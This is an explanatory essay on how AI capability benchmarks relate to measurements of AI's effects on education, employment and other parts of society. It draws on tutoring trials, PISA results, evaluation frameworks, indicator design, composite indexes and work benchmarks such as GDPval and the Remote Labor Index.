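# Measuring AI's effects on society, and how this relates to capability evaluations

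## What capability evaluations and impact measures each tell us

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A societal-impact measure shows how the use of AI changes outcomes for people, institutions or the economy, such as exam results, wages or trust in the news. To get a capability score, a tester needs the system and a set of tasks. To measure an impact, a researcher needs people who use the system for real purposes, enough time for effects to appear, and a way to estimate what would have happened without it. Capability scores are quicker to get, but how well they predict impact depends on how people deploy and use the system.

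### One tutoring chatbot, from test score to school system

Suppose a school authority is considering giving pupils a chatbot that helps with mathematics. The easiest check is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that tests language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on questions from teachers' exams. A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline here is a rough estimate of a trainee teacher's expected score, about 50%. The exam records cover more than 25,000 teachers but contain no results for individual questions, so the researchers gave each question the average mark of the exam paper it came from. Teachers also sit papers only in their own subjects, so nobody has taken the whole test that the models took.

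Knowing about teaching doesn't guarantee a good reply to a confused pupil. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and several models replied to the same pupil mistakes, scoring each reply against the average for that mistake. Experts consistently scored above average, and the stronger models came close to them. The novices and the weakest model scored below average.

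Whether such a score measures tutoring is a question of construct validity, or how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. A tutor also has to keep track of what the pupil already knows and what should come next. Experts evaluated LearnLM, a model with teaching dialogue in its training data, by saying which model's teaching they preferred. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) objects that these preferences do not directly test whether a model can follow a curriculum or estimate a pupil's knowledge, and cites results in which leading models did poorly on several such subtasks.

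None of these tests measures whether pupils learn. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year randomised trial of Khan Academy's online lessons and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The pupils were behind in mathematics and had an extra remedial period each day. They were randomly assigned to spend it either on Khan Academy, where Khanmigo could coach them without giving answers, or on the school's usual remedial work. About 96% of those with access tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that many pupils first tried to get the answer from the tutor,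 and that pupils largely stopped using it when it refused.

Assignment to Khan Academy raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil in the middle of the national ranking up by two or three percentile points. How much of that gain is due to AI depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. The control group provides a counterfactual only for the whole package of exercises and tutor. Isolating the tutor's effect would take a third group using Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off. Oreopoulos and Low instead rely on earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI, which found gains of similar size. Barshay concludes that the tutor added nothing. That is a little stronger than a comparison across separate studies can support, but the low use of the tutor is further evidence for it.

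The usual evidence about a whole school system is an indicator, a quantity tracked over time that stands for something harder to observe. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is an indicator of attainment. Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026) reported the 2025 results. El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reported that most pupils now use chatbots for schoolwork, and that those who do so daily score lower in science. But Hong (2026) notes in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that pupils who use AI once or twice a week do about as well as non-users.

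The OECD itself warned that the pattern does not prove causation, and pupils who are already struggling may rely on chatbots more. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists excessive use of AI as one cause among several, along with the teacher shortage and shorter attention spans. It also notes an unprecedented drop in the 2022 round, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The previous round's score is a good baseline for measuring change, but a poor estimate of what pupils would have scored without chatbots, because too much else changed between rounds.

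### Layers, orders and levels

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort these measurements. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers by what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the system and its parts, including outputs, training data, filters and the energy used to produce an answer. The human interaction layer covers people using the system, including whether it works for them and what side effects it has, such as relying on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers the wider setting in which the system is used, such as an economy, a natural environment, a school district or a clinic.

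According to Weidinger and colleagues, evaluators can work at all three layers at once and at any point in a system's life. Readers often mistake the layers for stages that run from the laboratory to a trial with users to the world. Before an AI tutor is built, a team can inspect the data it will learn from, run experiments on why children over-trust a confident helper, and study how earlier classroom software affected schools. Evaluators still need to repeat the capability tests years after release, because developers keep changing the model.

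The scheme is based on the claim that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so a capability score can only be a proxy for harm. Weidinger and colleagues think developers are best placed to test capabilities, companies that build products to study users, and governments and other outside bodies, often, to assess systemic effects. They acknowledge that the boundaries between these kinds of evaluation are blurry. For example, when hired testers try to trick a model into misbehaving, the result is evidence about the model's capabilities, but the amount of effort they needed is evidence about human interaction.

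*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI's effects into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs. Second-order effects are longer-term impacts that may follow from deployment, the use of a system for real tasks. Third-order effects are broader changes that come from AI's role in society. According to the paper, benchmarking can assess only first-order effects, while programme evaluation, the long-established practice of finding out whether a policy or service works, can assess the second and third. The paper does not use these terms consistently, since its abstract classes all long-term consequences, including workforce transformation, as "second-order". Any set of indicators that adopts the terms should therefore specify which definitions it uses.

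*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) makes a simpler division. It separates what evaluators can assess in a technical base system, before it has a particular application, from what they can assess only among people and in society. Some impacts therefore fall on the technical side, including carbon emissions and the working conditions of content moderators, because evaluators can examine both without knowing what the system will be used for. The paper defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any length of time, but it focuses on active, measurable harms, so a benefit such as an AI tutor raising students' marks would get little attention.

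| Measurement of the tutor | Weidinger and colleagues | Schwartz and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, quality of single replies | Capability | First order | Technical base system |
| How pupils use it and what they learn | Human interaction | Second order | People and society |
| Attainment and teaching across a school system | Systemic impact | Third order | People and society |

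The two frameworks correspond only loosely, and their terms are easy to confuse. Solaiman and colleagues use "system-level" for evaluations of the technology, whereas Weidinger and colleagues use "systemic" to refer to the world around it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) avoids this confusion by putting evaluations of models under "models" and evaluations of downstream impact under "deployment", with a separate heading for monitoring the AI field as a whole.

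### From a capability to an aggregate effect

A capability affects society through a chain of steps. A company builds the capability into a product, people or institutions adopt the product, they use it in some particular way, the use changes something for a person, and many such changes add up. As a rough formula:

aggregate effect ≈ people reached × uses per person × (effect per use − effect of what that use replaces) + effect of institutions adapting

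We shouldn't expect a good number for every term, but writing out the product shows that a capability score informs only part of one term, the effect per use, and that a value near zero for any term makes the whole product small. For the median pupil in Tennessee, about five of every six sessions with a mistake went by without a message to the tutor. If Khan Academy had doubled the value of every hint, it would have only doubled the tutor's small contribution. Getting that pupil to ask for help in every such session would have multiplied the contribution almost sixfold, provided the extra requests did as much good as the existing ones. Similarly, a mediocre system with a hundred million users can matter more than a brilliant one that people rarely use.

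Each link can fail for a different reason. When a company turns a model into a product, it adds instructions, filters and an interface. Khan Academy told its model to withhold answers, so a benchmark of correct answers would have measured something pupils were not meant to receive. The 2023 version was also in a separate tab, while the current one opens automatically after a wrong answer. This change raises a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained. The Tennessee figures describe pupils in remedial classes who used the older product, and may not apply to the new one.

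The next two links are adoption and the effect on each person, and at both there is a risk of measuring the wrong thing. Adoption looked nearly complete in the trial because 96% of pupils had tried the tutor, and an authority that tracked only that figure would have declared success. The effect on a person then depends on what they type and what the session replaces. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with a good teacher, an hour with older software, or nothing, and the same hint has a different value in each case.

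Multiplying the average number of uses per person by the average effect per use gives the correct effect per person only if heavy users gain as much from each use as light users. Otherwise, the correct figure is that product plus the covariance between number of uses and effect per use, which measures how the two vary together across people. The product alone is too low if the keenest pupils use a tutor most and also learn most from it, and too high if the daily users are mainly avoiding work. Averages are also a poor guide when the concern is one rare and terrible use, because a single case can outweigh millions of harmless ones.

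The last term in the formula is added rather than multiplied because AI also affects people who never use the product. For example, a teacher who sets different homework because of chatbots changes the lessons of the whole class. Trials can miss these effects. Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, point out that researchers almost always evaluate tutoring by randomising pupils within schools, which cancels out any benefit that spills over to classmates. Some effects exist only in the aggregate, so no study of a single user could detect them. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of knowledge and creative work growing more alike because everybody consults the same few systems.

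### Measuring continuously

All the terms in the formula change over time, so a single measurement goes out of date. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously track both capabilities and impacts, much as they track inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They distinguish measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time and using the results in policy. For example, an academic project in 2018 and a US government laboratory in 2019 had each found that commercial face recognition systems performed unevenly across demographic groups, but these were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results produced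 continuously. Many of their worked examples are tests of systems for bias or robustness, and they concede that datasets and metrics alone cannot capture how a system interacts with social forces. Their suggested pilot projects, such as tracking the deployment of AI in economically important tasks or recording concrete cases of harm across a country, come closer to measuring impact.

They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the gap to deploy systems whose harms fall on others, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Officials' knowledge would fall further behind industry's until some deployment surprised them and they passed hurried, badly informed laws. Others would do the measuring instead, most likely privately funded bodies with narrow commercial interests.

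Their proposal would leave part of that last problem unsolved, because they did not want governments to seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could expect to get. Within that limit, an education ministry could test an AI tutor's hints itself, but it would depend on the company to learn how often pupils across the country ask for hints.

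## Choosing indicators and arranging them across domains

A ministry that wants to monitor AI tutors first has to decide what to count, and the easiest numbers to get, such as how many pupils have tried the tutor, are often a poor guide. It is safer to start from the decision and come to the data late:

1. State the decision that the measurement will serve, who will make it and when.
2. Name the concern, or the hoped-for benefit, in ordinary words.
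3. Define the concept precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a case counts.
4. Choose a quantity that somebody can observe.
5. Fix a baseline, and a comparison group that stands in for what would have happened without the AI.
6. Write down, before collecting any data, how large a change would alter the decision.

The last step depends on the first, since how large a change matters depends on what somebody would do about it.

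### Working one concern through

For the middle steps, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) offer a four-level framework in *Position*. They adapted it from political science, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which includes the concept's observable signs and how to combine them. The measurement instruments are the tools and rules for recording those signs, such as test papers, marking schemes and software classifiers. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

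Suppose a school authority decides each June whether to renew its AI mathematics tutor, and teachers worry that pupils are becoming dependent on it. As a background concept, dependence could mean that pupils ask for help before trying, believe the tutor's wrong answers, feel anxious without it or can't do the work alone. The authority chooses the last meaning because it is paying for mathematics teaching. Under its systematised concept, a pupil is dependent if practising with the tutor leaves them less able to solve problems alone than practising without it would have.

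Under this definition, the right indicator is the mark on an unaided test, compared between pupils who practised with the tutor and pupils who never had it. The definition rules out using the gap between pupils' marks with the tutor and without it. Suppose tutored pupils average 80 with the tutor and 62 without it, while pupils who never had it average 58. The 18-mark gap may look like dependence, but the tutored pupils do better alone than the others.

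The instruments are then a test paper, a marking scheme, a supervised room without phones and a rule for pupils who are absent. Wallach and colleagues want to keep this stage separate from the definition so that more people can take part. Parents, for example, can argue about what dependence means without reading a marking scheme. Developers of AI benchmarks often skip the definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, offer only a broad idea of what a stereotype is, so the paid annotators had to use their own and could disagree on, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts.

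The authority gives every class the test in September as a baseline. It then switches off the tutor in a random half of the classes but leaves the exercises unchanged. Without this comparison group, a rise in marks by June would be weak evidence that the tutor helped, because pupils learn some mathematics in a year anyway.

The authority also writes down that it will drop the tutor if pupils who had it score at least 0.05 standard deviations lower in June than pupils who didn't. That difference is slightly smaller than the gain from the whole Khan Academy package in Tennessee. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomises individual pupils needs roughly 15.7/*d*² pupils in each group, or about 6,300 when *d* is 0.05. Adjusting for September marks lowers this number, while randomising whole classes raises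 it because classmates resemble one another. With only 1,000 pupils in each group, the authority could reliably detect only differences of about 0.125 or more. In that case, it should run the trial with neighbouring authorities or decide beforehand what it will do if the result is unclear.

The remaining task is to check whether to trust the numbers. An abstract concept has no known correct values to compare them with, so Wallach and colleagues recommend assessing validity through seven lenses. The right-hand column applies these to the tutor.

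| Lens | Question | A check on the dependence measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable? | A teacher notices that the test has no word problems |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover what matters, and do the instruments match it? | The definition misses pupils who could work alone but no longer try |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same or similar things? | Marks agree with teachers' ratings of independent work |
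| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Marks do not simply follow reading speed |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what people already know? | Pupils who missed many lessons score lower |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Marks predict next year's supervised exam results |
| Consequential validity | What does the measuring itself cause? | Teachers drill pupils for the June test |

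Established tests can fail these checks. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that models' scores on mathematical reasoning varied with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. They set no fixed threshold for validity, but ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high and a fresh check whenever someone uses a measure in a new setting. For example, a test of dependence that works for 12-year-olds in mathematics may not work for essay writing.

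### What evaluators already measure

Knowing what existing evaluations cover is useful before designing new instruments. Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that had been applied to a generative AI system, and sorted them by the three layers of their framework. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% tested capabilities, 9.1% looked at human interaction and 5.3% looked at systemic impact.

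Even where tests were plentiful, their coverage was narrow. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 17% dealt with links between occupations and two genders, and few looked at age, religion or disability. They found four evaluations of any kind for audio output and none for video.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to mid-December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations. They found the same shortage of work on users and society, though it was less severe for socioeconomic harms and threats to people's autonomy. They suggest that AI practitioners favour automated benchmarks because they know this method best. Outsiders can also query a company's model far more easily than they can inspect its training data.

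Both counts are now three years old. They also omit methods that nobody had yet tried on generative AI, so evaluators need not start from nothing in a layer where the survey found few evaluations. Weidinger and Isaac point out that researchers already have many ways to measure public trust and credibility, which evaluators could adapt to study misinformation.

In the more recent *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the topic was not evaluated, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete result with too little detail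 about the method, and 3 meant enough information to understand the result in context. For environmental and financial costs, hardware details from which a reader could estimate the cost also earned a 1.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. These averages exaggerate a real gap, because a developer gets a zero for every topic its report omits, while an outside group gets a score only for the topics it chose to study. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their search for outside studies, which favours studies that describe their methods in detail. The 0.77 appears to include evaluations that developers published after release. Judging by the paper's averages for each sector and its counts of missing topics, the release reports alone average about 0.56 over all seven topics and about 1.7 over the topics they mention. All of these scores measure how fully an evaluation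 was reported, so a thorough account of a badly designed test could still earn a 3.

Outsiders cannot fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) covered data and moderation labour, and the researchers found no third-party evaluations of it. A university can test a chatbot for bias without the company's help, but it cannot find out how many moderators the company hired or what it paid them. Reporting on environmental impact declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so difficulty alone cannot explain why so little is reported.

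Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each, to learn about motives. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common such motives are, and few people outside Europe and North America responded. But the accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

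By design, the study left out effects on people and society, such as inequality, trust and changes in employment. A developer could score 3 on all seven topics without reporting whether pupils learn more or workers keep their jobs.

### A grid of domains and stages

A grid can make such gaps visible. It has a row for each domain and a column for each stage between what a system can do and what happens in society. The version below has entries in only some cells.

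| Domain | Capability | Adoption and use | Effect on users | Aggregate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Match between AI's abilities and an occupation's demands | | | Share of employers who say AI led them to cut staff |
| Elections | Accuracy of answers about how to vote | Share of voters who ask a chatbot about candidates | | |
| Education | Quality of replies to pupils' mistakes | Share of practice days on which pupils message the tutor | Unaided test marks, compared with classes without the tutor | |

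The blank cells should stay in the published version. A team that lists only the indicators it has will tend to produce a long table about capability and use, and readers may mistake its length for broad coverage.

Data can also fill a cell without isolating AI's effect. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, which could supply the last cell of the employment row. But an employer's explanation for cutting staff doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not notice that AI led them to leave posts unfilled. Each entry therefore needs a note on its comparison group, or on the lack of one.

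The cells in a row can be compared only if they describe roughly the same systems, people and period. Capability scores are usually the newest figures and aggregate outcomes the oldest. PISA's 2025 results, for example, came out in 2026 and describe pupils who had used the chatbots of 2025 and earlier. If those results appear next to a benchmark score for a model from late 2026, a reader could conclude that better tutoring ability does nothing for attainment, even though the pupils had never used that model.

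Arranging indicators by domain suits governments, because ministries and statistics are already organized that way. Weidinger and colleagues instead sort by harm, with six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, damage to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Sorting by harm helps when the same problem appears in several domains, as misinformation does in classrooms and election campaigns, but it leaves out benefits.

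Sorting indicators by affected group shows who gains and who loses. For example, average marks can rise while those of pupils with disabilities fall. But dividing people into groups leaves smaller samples and requires more intrusive data. Weidinger and colleagues warn that recording sensitive traits can put communities at risk, and that fixed categories can distort fluid ones, such as ethnicity or gender identity.

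The grid could also group indicators by the institution responsible, with separate parts for developers, companies that build products and public bodies. Each indicator would then have an owner who can act on it. But some effects have no clear owner, and the interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that companies may neglect measurements that could embarrass them. It is probably most practical to keep domains as the rows and tag each indicator with the harm or benefit, the group and the institution, so that anyone can re-sort the same data.

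Some effects cross domains no matter how the rows are drawn. If employers hire fewer junior programmers, for example, fewer students may choose computing courses. The fall in enrolment would appear under education although its cause lies in employment, and treating the two changes as separate harms could count one loss twice. It helps to record each effect in the row where it is observed and note the suspected cause beside it. Energy use belongs to no single domain and needs its own row.

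### Dashboard or composite index

A dashboard shows indicators side by side, while a composite index weights and adds them into a single number. Stanford University's annual AI Index is closer to a dashboard, despite its name. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) lists the report's nine chapters, which include technical performance, the economy, education and public opinion. Technical performance has its own chapter, so a reader tracing one domain from capability to outcome may have to combine several chapters.

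The well-known composite indexes of AI mostly rate countries' capacity or policies, so a country could score well on preparedness while AI made its schools worse. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how the main indexes, including the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and Oxford Insights' AI Readiness Index, choose, group and weight their indicators. In February, the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, which measures national AI capabilities and governments' progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI.

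In an invented example, an index of social effects scores two countries, A and B, from 0 to 100 in each of three domains, where higher is better.

| | Elections | Employment | Education | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 60 | 61.7 | 58.75 |

With equal weights B comes out ahead, and with half of the weight on elections A does. Nothing about either country has changed. Education cannot affect the ranking because the two scores are the same, so the difference between the totals is

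A − B = 30 × (weight on elections) − 35 × (weight on employment).

A leads whenever elections get more than 7/6 of the weight given to employment. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, A takes the lead when elections get more than about 37% of the total, slightly above an equal share of 33%. Reasonable people could disagree by that much, so the ranking mostly reflects their values.

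The ranking also depends on choices less visible than the weights. To put employment on a scale from 0 to 100, someone must decide what counts as the worst and best possible result. Doubling the width of that range around its midpoint would change A's 40 to 45 and B's 75 to 62.5. With equal weights, A would then lead by 61.7 to 57.5. Adding scores also lets a good result offset a bad one, so A's overall score of 60 doesn't reveal its 40 in employment. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises uneven results more. On the original scale, it puts B ahead by 60.8 to 57.7.

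When a dashboard shows thirty numbers, a minister can quote the three that improved, and readers still weight the numbers in their heads without saying how. An index at least has explicit weights that critics can challenge. It makes sense when somebody has to rank options, for example to divide a fixed budget, and a legitimate process has agreed on the weights. It should be published with its components and the weights at which the ranking changes. A short dashboard is the better default for tracking social effects over time. Weidinger and colleagues also caution that merging tests into a single result makes it harder to notice when one of them is invalid.

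### When the number becomes a target

Once money or reputation depends on an indicator, people have a reason to raise the number without improving what it measures. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. If a company's fee depends on how many pupils message its tutor, it can make the tutor open each session with a question that calls for a reply. A school that wants good unaided marks can encourage its weakest pupils to stay at home on test day, which is why the authority needs its rule about absences before the test. The scale that Reuel and colleagues used would be especially easy to game, since one vague sentence can raise a developer's score from 0 to 1.

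For tests of AI systems, Weidinger and colleagues recommend separating the evaluations that guide development from those that provide assurance of safety. Different people should run them, and developers should not see the assurance tests or be able to infer their contents. Secrecy is harder with social indicators, because the public has to know how a government counts unemployment or marks an exam. One safeguard is to pair a target with a measure that would worsen if people cheated. For example, a contract for an AI tutor could reward use only if students' marks without the tutor do not fall, with someone other than the company or the school running the test.

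An index's weights also show governments which improvements would raise their overall score most. If elections carry half of the weight and employment a quarter, a one-point gain in elections raises the index as much as a two-point gain in employment. Governments may then work on whichever score is easiest to raise.

### Making the capability column readable

The capability column poses a different difficulty, because an official in an education or employment ministry may not know what a benchmark score means. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* presents nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. Three deal with the physical world (vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence). The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge and memory, and critical thinking, which includes awareness of one's own thinking. Each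 scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, at level 1 to the full corresponding human ability at level 5.

The OECD chose to measure abilities rather than tasks because an economy contains thousands of tasks, most of which require several abilities. Human abilities also change slowly, so the scales should remain usable after AI systems have become too good for a particular benchmark to measure their progress. A core group of 30 specialists in computing, psychology and assessment helped to build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly. It describes the state of the art across all kinds of systems, so the AI tutor that a school buys may perform below that level.

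The evidence behind the ratings is uneven. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so experts filled the gaps with their own judgement. The scales also vary in whether they compare AI with an average person or an expert. The levels run from easy to hard, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5, so averaging the nine ratings would be hard to justify.

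The scales' greatest weakness at present is that their ratings, which place AI between levels 2 and 3, date from November 2024. *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025, which the OECD planned to do in early 2026. AI has advanced too much since November 2024 for the old ratings to be used as a description of current systems, but the scales could still be useful with new ones.

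In education, the OECD expects the scales to inform both the use of AI in teaching and decisions about which abilities pupils will still need. A high rating for AI on an ability cannot settle whether pupils should learn it. People may want children to write and reason well even if machines can do both, because these abilities matter for more than earning a living.

For employment, the OECD (2026) has since compared the nine abilities with the demands of occupations. Exposure usually means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The OECD instead calculates an AI Capability Gap, the distance between what AI can do and what an occupation requires, and treats a small gap as high potential exposure. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support jobs have the smallest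 gap, while jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility have the largest.

The OECD intends the measure to help people think about the next five to ten years, and notes that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change. A small gap could precede job losses, higher output per worker or no change. An employment ministry would still need figures on how many firms employing people in those occupations use AI, and what happens to those workers.

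## How well capability scores predict results in real use

Suppose a small architecture firm reads that a new model leads a benchmark of professional work, and considers using the model for drawings it now commissions from freelancers. To infer a saving from the score, the firm has to assume that the benchmark measures the ability its name suggests, that this ability extends to the firm's own projects, that clients will accept the drawings, and that briefing the model and checking its work will take less time than the model saves. A regulator reading the same score makes similar assumptions, but the last one concerns harm, such as whether a criminal could get the model to work outside a test. Researchers have gathered a lot of evidence about the first assumption but much less about the last.

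### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and used a keyword search and a small language model to screen out irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine specialists read the rest. For each benchmark, one reviewer recorded the phenomenon its developers wanted to measure (such as reasoning), the task that stood in for it, the scoring metric and the developers' claims. A second reviewer sorted these notes into fixed categories so that the team could count them.

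Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Relying on such data can distort a score. For example, exams written for pupils without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result on such an exam is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

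Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often cannot tell whether a two-point lead is luck. About half gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison buyers most need. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

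In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked whether benchmarks of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and whether benchmarks of different concepts diverge (discriminant validity), two of the lenses that Wallach and colleagues recommend. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often produced weakly related rankings. The format of a benchmark's questions and scoring was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the concept it was meant to measure.

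BBQ is a test of social bias that describes ambiguous situations and asks, for instance, which of two people is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a regulator who accepts it as evidence of fairness may be relying on a measure of reasoning. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that any of them is badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently.

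### Benchmarks made from paid work

Economic benchmarks try to come closer to real use by setting tasks that somebody would pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at OpenAI. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within those, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a price quotation or a report on an insurance claim. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

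Experts in the occupation compare unlabeled work from the model and the human professional on a subset of 220 tasks. The score is usually the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. A third-party version called GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to rank models against one another, so its results don't show how often they match a professional.

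The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on 240 real commissions, most of them collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Three people judge each project and the majority decides, with 94.4% agreement between evaluators (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

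When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In the newest published results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With about 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval around 15.8% is roughly 12% to 21%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the increase and gave the top score as 16.1%.

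| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Mostly past freelance commissions |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| A pass | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equal |
| Versions of GPT-5.2 | 71% to 74% | 2.1% to 2.5% |
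| Top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

GPT-5.2's GDPval scores alone could suggest that AI was about to take over office work, while the RLI scores suggest that it could do almost none of it. The kind of work tested probably explains most of the gap, since the scoring rules are too similar to explain it. RLI includes only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, which favours multimedia and excludes back-end programming. GDPval's tasks lean towards research and writing, where models are strongest. Project length is a less likely explanation than it seems, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did not succeed less often on RLI projects that had taken people longer.

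Scores also depend on the time and tools a model is given. A model on the early RLI had an hour per project, and its Linux desktop could not run common professional software such as Photoshop, as Brand and Burnham point out. For the 2026 results, the evaluators allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better test conditions as well as better models.

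Neither percentage is a share of jobs or of the economy. Both benchmarks supply a complete brief and exclude conversation with a client or colleague. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request omitted context. A rising automation rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer commissions. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

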